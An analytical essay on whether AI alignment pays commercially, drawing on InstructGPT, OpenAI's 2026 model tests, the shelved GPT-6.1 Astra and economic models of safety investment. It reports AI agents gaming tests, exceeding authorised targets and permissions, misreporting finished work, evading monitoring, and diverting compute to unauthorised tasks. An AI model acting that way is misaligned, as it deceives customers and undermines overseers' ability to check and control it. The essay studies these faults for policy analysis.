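# Is Aligning Advanced AI in the Commercial Interest of Its Developers?

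## What would it mean for alignment to be in a company's interest?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value. Companies that sell access to AI systems now do much of this work, and they have commercial reasons to care about the results. For example, a customer who catches a coding assistant faking its test results may cancel the subscription. Economists, AI researchers and people in the industry disagree about how much alignment these reasons will lead companies to achieve. Some expect companies competing to make AI useful to also make it safe as a by-product, while others think companies will fix only the faults that lose them sales.

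Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partners' sales. OpenAI earns about half its money from businesses and half from consumers, and it lost $10.9 billion on operations that quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Anthropic also slipped back into an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Shortly afterwards it went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, according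 to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Google is under less strain because, like Microsoft and Amazon, it earns large revenues from the same data centres in which it trains its models, as an August commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out.

### Aligned with whom?

The word "aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has operator alignment (they call it "direct" alignment) when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on other people. It has social alignment when it also respects the interests of everyone else its actions affect.

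Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. The model succeeds but also makes politics more polarised, and when Mark finds out, he leaves it running. As far as Mark is concerned the model works, so operator alignment holds, but social alignment fails. In a second version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The same model now fails at operator alignment too, because Mark gave it too narrow a goal. Whether the person in charge minds the harm therefore determines whether anyone with the power to fix it has a reason of their own to do so.

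Operator alignment alone is hard. Korinek and Balwit break it into working out what the operator's goal is, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to carry it out. For example, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the phone calls his boss and wakes him up. Mistakes like this affect the person who bought the product, who will probably complain.

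For simplicity, Korinek and Balwit treat the party that creates a system and the party that runs it as a single operator, though they note that the two can be separate. They usually are separate in the market for frontier models, where one company trains the model and a bank, a hospital or a student uses it. Suppose Mark had rented his recommender from an AI company. He would be satisfied and renew his contract, and the people harmed by the polarisation would have no contract to cancel because they are not the company's customers. Commercial arguments for alignment therefore apply most directly to operator alignment. Advertising complicates even this case, because the user is then no longer the only customer. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had begun showing advertisements to ChatGPT's free users and to subscribers on its cheapest plan.

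Social alignment is harder to define than operator alignment because people disagree about what they want from AI. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, turns everyone's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking for society. Korinek and Balwit use a definition that doesn't require such a ranking. They say a system violates social alignment when it makes a choice that society generally agrees it should not make. Where society is split, their definition doesn't determine whether the choice is a violation. Harming someone isn't always a violation either. A company whose AI wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, but most societies permit competition and think it useful. What society would want is therefore clear for some outcomes, such as avoiding mass death, and quite vague for others.

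### Externalities and the alignment tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets people make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim bears the harm, which is not part of the cost of developing the product. Externalities can also be positive, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits far more people than its maker can charge.

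The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance a developer bears to align a model. At one extreme the tax is zero. At the other, aligning a system would make it useless, according to *alignment tax* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes getting developers to accept the tax from doing research that lowers it. An alignment windfall, by contrast, is a measure that makes AI safer in the long run and also earns its developer money now.

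### The company and the people in it

Here, a company's commercial interest means whatever raises its expected profit, its market value or its chance of survival. This is distinct from what its founders and staff personally want, though arguments about AI safety often conflate the two. For example, a common reply to fears of catastrophe is that the people who run AI companies have families, and money would be no use to them if everyone died, so they would not build something they believed would kill them. This is a plausible claim about their motives, but it does not show that avoiding catastrophe is in the company's commercial interest.

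One reason is investors' control over executives. In *AI companies are just companies* (Financial Times, April 2026), Robert Armstrong accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely wants to steer AI away from bad outcomes, but considers this irrelevant. Armstrong argues that investors have put in enormous sums and expect a high return, so they will push out an executive who is too cautious, and when profit conflicts with a company's principles "profit will win every time". That last claim goes further than the column's evidence. The column shows how much money is at stake and how nervous the markets are (a report that OpenAI had missed internal targets moved the whole Nasdaq), but it gives no example of an executive who lost a job for being careful. Some developers have also adopted legal forms meant to loosen investors' hold, such as the public benefit corporation, whose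 directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Still, the pressure Armstrong describes is real, and a founder's private fears don't remove it.

Shareholders and employees can also have different amounts to lose. A company's value cannot fall below zero, so its shareholders lose the same amount in an accident that bankrupts the company whether or not the accident also wrecks a city. An employee who lives in the city loses far more if it is wrecked. The wish to survive gives a founder a reason to prevent a catastrophe that the founder believes in, but hardly any reason to worry about Mark's polarised users or about a danger the founder thinks remote. Profit sometimes gives a stronger reason. For example, a company whose customers refuse to buy a dishonest model has a reason to make it honest even if nobody on the staff cares about honesty.

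### The question, stated precisely

The question is whether a developer that seeks only profit, with no legal constraints and no altruism in its leadership, would spend as much on alignment as society would want. Real developers all operate under some law and employ people with consciences. We set both aside to see how much alignment spending the profit motive would produce by itself, and so how much law or conscience would have to add.

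In a hypothetical case, a fix to a model costs $10 million. Customers would pay $4 million more for the improved model, and the fix would spare outsiders $30 million of harm. The fix would leave society as a whole $24 million better off, but the developer would lose $6 million, so a developer that cares only about profit would not make it.

Let *s* be a developer's spending on alignment, *R*(*s*) the revenue that spending brings in, and *E*(*s*) the benefit to people the developer cannot charge. A profit-seeking developer spends until the last dollar brings in just one dollar of revenue, where *R*′(*s*) = 1. The best level of spending for society is where *R*′(*s*) + *E*′(*s*) = 1. If each additional dollar achieves less than the one before and *E*′(*s*) is positive, the developer spends less than that.

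*E* includes effects on other firms in the industry as well as harm to strangers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing companies build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because some of the value goes to those other companies. *E*′(*s*) can also be negative. Money spent making Mark's recommender better at its job is alignment spending in the operator's sense, but it adds to the polarisation.

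The claim that alignment is in a company's interest could mean that the profit motive leads the company to do some alignment work or, more strongly, to do enough of it. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, makes a good case for the weaker claim, arguing that the pressure to release new models has also given developers a powerful reason to build better alignment tools. The main evidence comes from Petri, an AI auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other misbehaviour, which a separate model then scores. Anthropic's scores improved markedly during 2025, and Rinehart also credits Google and OpenAI with significant progress, though not xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Since xAI faced the same competition, the improvement elsewhere could owe as much to the convictions of the staff as to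 the market, and Rinehart does not try to separate the two. Rinehart does not assert the stronger claim, and allows that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

Markets can discourage misalignment and still not discourage it enough. Pinter (2026) shows one way this can happen in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, an economic model from the Bank for International Settlements. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. Market prices limit this diversion, which supports the weak claim. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and an investor deciding how much AI capacity to install treats that risk as given because each firm contributes so little to it. In the simplest version of the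 model, under conditions that Pinter sets out, firms then install more AI than is good for people overall.

### "Alignment by default"

"Enough" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. An economist asks whether a company spends the amount that best balances costs and benefits for society. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to ask whether the spending will produce an aligned AI. A company could spend less than the economist's ideal and still succeed if alignment turns out to be cheap, or spend the ideal amount and still might fail if alignment turns out to be very hard.

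In discussions of AI risk the second meaning usually goes under the name "alignment by default", the idea that alignment might arrive without any special effort. A 2026 post on LessWrong usefully separated three versions of it and gave rough credences:

- Default techniques (about 15 percent): ordinary training methods, such as labelling data as well as possible with whatever tools are to hand, are sufficient.
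- Default market (about 30 percent): those methods fall short, but companies competing to sell useful, reliable and harmless products close the gap, with no regulation or special coordination.
- Default government (about 20 percent): the market falls short too, but familiar policy tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits make up the difference.
- Something more unusual (about 35 percent): none of this is sufficient.

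These are one person's guesses, and the post's author said that the categories blur into one another. The four figures add up to 100, so the 30 percent has to be the chance that techniques alone fail *and* the market solves the problem. Adding the 15 percent gives a 45 percent chance that the world needs nothing beyond commercial pressure. On these numbers, the strong claim, in its "does the job" sense, is slightly more likely to be false than true.

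One commenter questioned the jump from 15 to 45. Researchers who apply the default techniques already have an incentive, the commenter argued, because they do not want to build something that kills them, so it was unclear why adding customers' preferences would make success three times as likely. The author replied only that they did not see how the comparison followed from the numbers. A better answer is that even motivated researchers need a budget, and revenue from customers who insist on reliable models pays for staff and computing time that the researchers could not get by asking. The objection keeps some force, since customers will pay to fix only the faults they can notice, and these may not include the ones that frighten researchers most. Another commenter argued that regulation, not competition, gives companies an incentive to make harmless products, and that regulation may come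 too slowly if AI improves very fast.

Other people who use the phrase often ask a narrower question. John Wentworth's 2020 post *Alignment By Default* gave about a 10 percent chance that deep learning would produce aligned AI if it simply continued on its course. That is a question about techniques and doesn't involve customers. The blogger agarriga is far more hopeful in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, and is "fairly convinced" by research on recent language models that alignment is basically happening already. But agarriga means alignment with intent, and the recommender that Mark was content to leave running would meet that standard.

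## Why do customers pay for aligned models?

Companies can sell operator alignment. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. People buy agents to save work, and they save little if they have to check everything the agent did. Suppose an accounting firm has an agent reconcile 100 accounts, and the agent fails on five of them. If it reports which five, a clerk redoes those. If it reports that all 100 are done, the firm must either check them all or accept five hidden errors. If each check costs $20 and each error costs $1,000, the firm will spend $2,000 checking every account rather than lose $5,000 to errors. It would therefore pay up to $2,000 more for an agent that is no better at accounting but reports its failures honestly. This assumes the firm can tell which agent is honest, which it may learn only from experience.

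For a similar reason, customers will pay for an agent that follows instructions and stays within its permissions. A firm can limit the damage a disobedient agent does by denying it access to payments or client records, but then staff must do every part of the job that needs that access. A firm that trusts the agent can give it more of the job.

Alignment matters more to customers as agents work for longer without supervision. Someone who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer right away and catches some mistakes. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, most of which nobody checks. If each step carries a chance *q* of a serious lapse, such as ignoring an instruction, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is 1 percent, that chance is 90 percent for a 10-step task but only 5 percent for a 300-step task. Cutting *q* to 0.1 percent raises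 it from 90 to 99 percent for the short task and from 5 to 74 percent for the long one. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes. Still, a developer that wants to sell agents for longer tasks needs a much lower rate of lapses than one selling a chatbot.

### InstructGPT

Alignment made models more useful well before agents were common. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more story assignments, presumably because assignments often come in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who reported this example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned"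 and retrained the model to follow instructions. The retrained model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The scores are set up so that the probability of a contractor preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance.
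3. The first model practised on about 31,000 customer prompts, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, so a model trained too hard to maximize its scores can produce answers that score well but aren't good. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from the model they had trained in step one.

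The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. The small model was better at giving people what they had asked for, on the kinds of request OpenAI's customers were sending, even though it contained no more knowledge than the large one.

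The retraining was also inexpensive. The runs for the largest model used less than 2 percent of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. Jan Leike, one of the project's two leaders, has put the share of the total cost at 5 to 20 percent once staff and contractors are included. At first the retrained model did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. They wrote that this mattered commercially because a technique with a high tax might not catch on. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

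InstructGPT is probably the best single piece of evidence that alignment can be profitable, though the people judging it were paid contractors rather than customers. It was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions and substantially more truthful, but no less biased. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, no fewer without that instruction, and far more when told to be toxic. The results were uneven partly because the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even though they asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first in the final evaluation. The model improved most in the ways its user would notice, and in most cases it still followed instructions that could harm other people.

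### Reward hacking as a product defect

Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on without doing the intended task. A coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might write the expected answers into the program, so that it passes the tests but doesn't work. This is worse for the customer than an ordinary bug, because the customer was relying on the tests to check the work.

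By 2026 developers were advertising their progress on faults of this kind. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the new model the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. One of the tests behind this claim gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking exercise and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Going beyond the target resembles reward hacking because the model pursues a result by a method its operator has ruled out. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

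| OpenAI's tests (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Misbehaves while operating a computer | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same, with an automatic reviewer switched on | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Makes false claims about its own capabilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |

These rates don't reflect everyday use. OpenAI picked the computer tasks because they tend to provoke misbehaviour, and it ran the first test without the safeguards that customers normally get. The drop from one generation to the next is more informative, and Anthropic's models showed one too. On the same computer-use test, Claude Fable 5 misbehaved 18.3 percent of the time and its successor, Fable 5.1, 9.5 percent. One would expect such drops if business buyers across the market want agents that behave, but, as with the Petri scores, the convictions of the developers' staff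 could also have produced them.

The announcement also included praise from business customers. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, said the model pointed out unsupported assumptions, and the trading firm Jane Street said the model's code needed less rework. OpenAI chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence of what the average customer thinks, but they show what the company thinks will sell. Harvey was praising the model's candour about what the documents did not establish, a form of honesty that alignment researchers look for and law firms value as good service.

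With an automatic reviewer watching its actions, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 4.3 percent of the time (third row of the table), not far above GPT-6 Astra without one. A company can therefore sell a poorly aligned model together with something that blocks its worst actions. OpenAI admits that its safety checks sometimes pause or stop legitimate work. Such interruptions give a company some reason to fix the model itself, but a weaker one than if monitoring didn't exist.

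OpenAI also found that when testers asked GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers read that reasoning to look for hidden misalignment, meaning wrong goals that do not show in ordinary use or testing. A customer who sees only finished work could not notice this change.

### The model OpenAI did not sell

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without human help, but worse at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where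 that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

This could mean that alignment had become a condition of sale, or that OpenAI was being more careful than its sales required. There are good reasons to believe the commercial explanation. The two faults are the ones the accounting firm would pay to avoid. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier as its most aligned model, so customers who upgraded would have got a less aligned model than the one it had just advertised. And OpenAI lost fairly little by waiting, because customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra, and a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later. OpenAI seems to have sold the smaller model of the cancelled generation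 in the meantime, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol's prices as unchanged from GPT-6.1 Sol's.

On the other side, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that strayed beyond its target in 48 percent of test cases. Customers evidently put up with that, at least with safeguards switched on, so they might have put up with GPT-6.1 Astra as well. Zeff describes it as rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety, which is a little odd if customers had been insisting on alignment all along. (Perhaps they had started to expect more once GPT-6 Astra was available.)

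Jain also said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and for customers, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra that could block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview. Customers don't see a model at that stage, but when OpenAI's own staff use it, OpenAI is the operator and has an ordinary business interest in not running an unsafe model that is skilled at hacking on its own network. OpenAI also had to consider investors, because both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and a scandal could have lowered the share price.

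A clearer test would be a model that passed on everything customers notice but failed on something they would never see. A developer that withheld such a model would be giving up sales for the sake of safety. Customers would eventually have discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, so either safety or commercial interest could explain its cancellation. Commercial interest seems sufficient, but that doesn't make it the true explanation, and the people who made the decision may have had several reasons.

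OpenAI marketed the replacement differently. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with professional work and lower costs, and covers safety and alignment only near the end, just before pricing. The replacement's price per unit of text was 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's. One launch page is weak evidence, but the page's order would make sense if buyers treat alignment like the brakes on a car, which have to work but don't otherwise affect which car they choose. In that case, extra spending on alignment would bring in a lot of revenue until customers are satisfied, and very little after that.

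### Alignment windfalls

Some people in the industry think that finding more alignment windfalls could increase the overlap between profit and safety. On a strict definition, a windfall must raise the company's profit within about a year. These people argue that startups are very good at finding profitable ideas and very quick to drop costly ones. Startups will therefore try to avoid an alignment tax, especially as more competitors arrive, whereas companies will copy a windfall out of self-interest. But a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret, so advocates conclude that researchers should look for windfalls and publish them.

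Training on human feedback is the standard example of alignment work that makes a model more valuable. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". It once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to banks and schools. Further training, similar to that used for InstructGPT, made the public version both safer and more valuable.

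Another example is factored cognition, breaking a hard problem into small pieces that people can inspect and then combining the results. Elicit, an AI research assistant, works this way. Its staff say that building a trustworthy system and building a good product are the same job, because users stake their reputations on its answers. The staff have an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound as long as the method's answers are competitive in quality. If one large model working through the whole problem gave better answers at a lower price, factored cognition would become a tax. Tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may also be a windfall, because they help engineers find bugs and could help researchers detect deception.

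A sceptic could accept all of these examples but object that money spent on alignment can't be spent on making the model cheaper, more capable or more engaging, which usually sells better. The reply is that companies have worked on capability and cost for much longer, so more of the easy improvements remain in alignment. Businesses buying agents to do office work also care much more about whether a model follows instructions than whether it is engaging. This reply is fairly convincing for instruction-following but much less so for research on scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), unless scheming starts to spoil customers' work.

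There is also some doubt about whether the profitable measures will help to align far more powerful AI, which a windfall is supposed to do. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work didn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They argued that it was still worth doing because real customers provide quick feedback on what works, and because several proposals for aligning superhuman systems include the same technique. This argument is reasonable, but the technique depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as the work gets more advanced.

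### Do customers decide what AI values?

A more ambitious argument is that customers will largely determine the values of future AI. Companies that don't give customers what they want lose out to those that do, and laws constrain them all. Market forces and regulation already shape commercial models such as GPT-4. If AI improves gradually, with many companies selling it throughout, the structure of the market will matter more than the character of any chief executive. There may then be no moment when one team builds the first "general" AI and its values become the AI's values, which is what people who worry about the personal morals of AI executives often imagine.

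This argument is a useful corrective, but it assumes that researchers solve the technical problem of giving an AI the values its makers intend. If they do, customers may have a large say in which values a company chooses. Customer demand can fund the technical work, as InstructGPT shows, but it can't guarantee that the work succeeds. The argument's proponents also concede that training frontier models is so expensive that only a few companies may be able to do it, which would leave unhappy customers with fewer alternatives.

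Ouyang and colleagues asked whom they had aligned InstructGPT to. They had aligned it to their contractors, to themselves as the writers of the contractors' instructions, and to the OpenAI customers who supplied the prompts. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI had admitted the customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Those customers might not have had their users' interests at heart. The researchers noted that one might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which is what Mark wanted from his recommender. A market that gives such a customer what it ordered has delivered operator alignment, and the users and everyone else affected have to rely on the regulation that the argument also counts on.

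## How much safety do economic models say a market will supply?

Cases like InstructGPT show that customers pay for some alignment, but they don't show whether a market supplies as much as society would want. Economists study that question by writing down what each party wants and working out what they would all do. Tsoy and Pinter both did this in the autumn of 2026 and got quite different results. In Pinter's model, firms install too much AI, while in Tsoy's, competing firms in a supply chain can buy more safety than would maximise their joint profits. Much of the difference comes from the kind of harm each author modelled.

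### A provider and the firms that use its model

For example, the firms that build on the provider's language model in Tsoy's supply chain could be competing travel agencies that use a customer service chatbot. The chatbot saves money, but it may give unqualified legal advice when someone asks about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a penalty. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider can pay for training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for further training that helps only itself.

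The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

At each stage everyone maximises profit, knowing what has already happened and foreseeing what will follow. The main symbols are:

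| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | Number of firms |
| γ | How similar the firms' products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) |
| *n* | The provider's safety investment, in data points |
| *k* | A firm's own safety investment, in data points |
| ρ | How well the provider's data transfers to a firm's task, between 0 and 1 |
| *b* | The accident costs, per unit sold, that safety data can reduce |
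| β | How quickly more data reduces accidents |
| λ, λₚ | The price of a data point for a firm and for the provider |
| *A* | How much profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one |
| φ | The provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

A firm's safety level is *k* + *n*^ρ, its own data plus a discounted amount of the provider's. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth 100 of the firm's own. Accidents add *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β to the cost of each unit sold, so the firm chooses *k* to minimise

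*Ab*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β + λ*k*.

One more data point costs λ and saves β*Ab*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^(β+1). The firm keeps adding data until the two are equal. Solving for the safety level at that point gives

*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

This is the firm's target. The firm adds to the provider's work until the total reaches *k*ₘ, and adds nothing if the provider has already exceeded that level.

The target depends on *b*, which includes only the costs the firm bears. When β is 1, the target is proportional to the square root of *b*, so a firm that bears a quarter of the harm it causes aims for half the safety level it would choose if it bore all the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. In Tsoy's model, such harm corresponds to a low *b*.

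### Can firms buy too much safety?

Tsoy compares this target with the one that would maximise the combined profits of the provider and all the firms. The formula is the same except that *A* is smaller. The firms' *A* is (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times the value that maximises combined profits. With five firms and γ = 0.8, this ratio is 4.4/1.2, or about 3.7. If β is 1, the ratio of the two targets is the square root of that, so the firms' target is about 1.9 times the one that maximises combined profits.

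The firms overspend on safety because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. In this example, about 73 cents of every dollar a firm gains by cutting its costs comes out of the other firms' profits. Each firm ignores that loss when it decides how much to spend.

Joint profit is a poor measure of what society wants, so Tsoy also calculates "market welfare", which adds the benefit that consumers get from the products. By this measure, the five firms overshoot by only about 9 percent. Market welfare still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. If we put the same five firms into the appendix's formula, their target is too low once the harm they don't pay for exceeds about 22 percent of the accident costs they do pay. The overshoot therefore depends on firms bearing most of the cost of accidents. (The 22 percent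 figure assumes that enough safety data would remove the harm entirely. If some harm remains however much data firms collect, safer products can increase that harm by increasing sales.) Harm to people who aren't customers would enter the formula in the same way if it grew with sales.

Competition leads firms to spend more on safety than suits them jointly, but it also has a second effect that works against safety. Going from two firms to five, with γ still at 0.8, lowers each firm's target by about 20 percent. Each firm now sells less, so it gains less from making each unit cheaper and has less profit to protect.

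### Why the provider invests too little

The provider in this model suffers no direct loss from accidents. It invests in safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model. As long as the firms are still topping up to their target, an extra data point from the provider doesn't make any product safer. It saves the firms money, because each of the *m* firms can buy ρ*n*^(ρ−1) fewer data points of its own. For the industry as a whole, the provider should continue until

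*m*λρ*n*^(ρ−1) = λₚ.

The provider bargains over the fee, so it receives only a share of that saving. With a subscription fee, its share is φ, and it stops investing when φ*m*λρ*n*^(ρ−1) = λₚ. It then invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the best level, which is a quarter of that level when φ and ρ are both 0.5. If the provider charges by the amount of text processed, it invests even less, about an eighth of the best level in the five-firm example.

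Total safety need not fall as a result. Suppose a data point costs the provider $1 and a firm $40, and each of the five firms has a target of 200:

| | Best plan for the industry | What bargaining produces |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's data points | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Worth to each firm | 100 | 50 |
| Each firm adds | 100 | 150 |
| Safety level | 200 | 200 |
| Total cost | $30,000 | $32,500 |

The products are equally safe either way, but the industry wastes $2,500 because five firms each do work that the provider could have done once. The provider's underinvestment lowers safety only when the best plan includes more safety than the firms' target, because no firm would make up the shortfall above that target.

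This is reassuring only if the firms can do the work themselves. A travel agency can probably train a chatbot to refuse legal questions. It is unlikely to have the skills, or the access to the model's internals, to find and remove a hidden goal, so a fault like that would probably stay in the model if the provider left it there.

### Standards, fines and subsidies

Tsoy uses the model to compare several policies, assuming the regulator can enforce them perfectly. A minimum standard for the finished products raises safety if it exceeds the firms' target and otherwise has no effect. A minimum standard for the provider's model never lowers total safety. A moderate one also raises the industry's combined profit while firms are still adding safety of their own, because it corrects some of the provider's underinvestment. Very strict standards could lead firms to stop using the model or drive the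 provider out of the market.

Fines for accidents raise *b* and therefore safety, but again reduce profit. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee. Subsidies raise both profits and investment, but someone has to pay for them. While firms are topping up, a subsidy to the firms raises total safety, whereas a subsidy to the provider mainly saves the industry money.

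*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can do harm, whereas in Tsoy's model it is at worst useless. The paper describes a market with one provider and one specialist firm that adapts the provider's model. The provider builds the model to a safety level *x* at a cost of *x*², and the specialist raises it to *y* at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². In the main example, the product earns revenue equal to *y*, which the two companies share.

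Suppose they share the revenue equally. The specialist then adds 0.25 of safety, however much the provider has built, because at that point the cost of adding slightly more equals the extra revenue it would receive. The provider builds 0.25 for the same reason. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the market already supplied. Safety then falls to 0.49, because the provider can build nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist only just breaks even, but it prefers that to having no product to sell. The provider earns 0.245 without spending anything, more than the 0.19 it earned before.

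The drop in this example is tiny, but it can be larger when the provider takes more of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that in games of this type, some weak standard will backfire whenever each company gets a share of the revenue. A standard at or above the level the market already supplies cannot backfire.

They also found that regulating both companies can increase safety and profits. If the provider must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Each company is willing to invest more if the other does too, but neither can rely on the other's promise. Regulation makes the promise binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

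A weak standard doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model because the firms respond differently to a less safe AI model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same 0.25 to whatever it gets, so without regulation a provider that cuts back ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The weak standard removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. Tsoy's firms top up to *k*ₘ with or without a rule, so a standard below *k*ₘ gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. Tsoy attributes the contrast to the earlier model's simpler cost function and lack of direct competition between firms. Neither paper tests whether real firms compensate for a less safe AI model.

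### An agent that diverts computing capacity

In the supply-chain models, accidents are mistakes that become rarer with more safety work. In Pinter's model, agents have their own objective, which can lead them to divert computing capacity from useful work, such as writing software, to an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. A firm's owner knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

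Let *u* be the capacity the agent puts into useful work and *d* the capacity it diverts. (These letters replace Pinter's, several of which already have another meaning above.) The agent divides its capacity to maximise

*h*(*D*)Π(*u*) + ψ log(1 + *d*/*d*₀).

Π(*u*) is the firm's profit. *D* is the total diversion by all agents in the economy, and *h*(*D*) is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits all of them. The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The weight ψ measures how misaligned the agent is, and *d*₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops improving the score. If the agent diverts anything, it stops where

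*h*(*D*)Π′(*u*) = ψ/(*d*₀ + *d*).

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit of capacity, and the right side is the gain in score. The owner has some protection only because the agent gives weight to profit, since an agent that cared only about its score would divert all the capacity.

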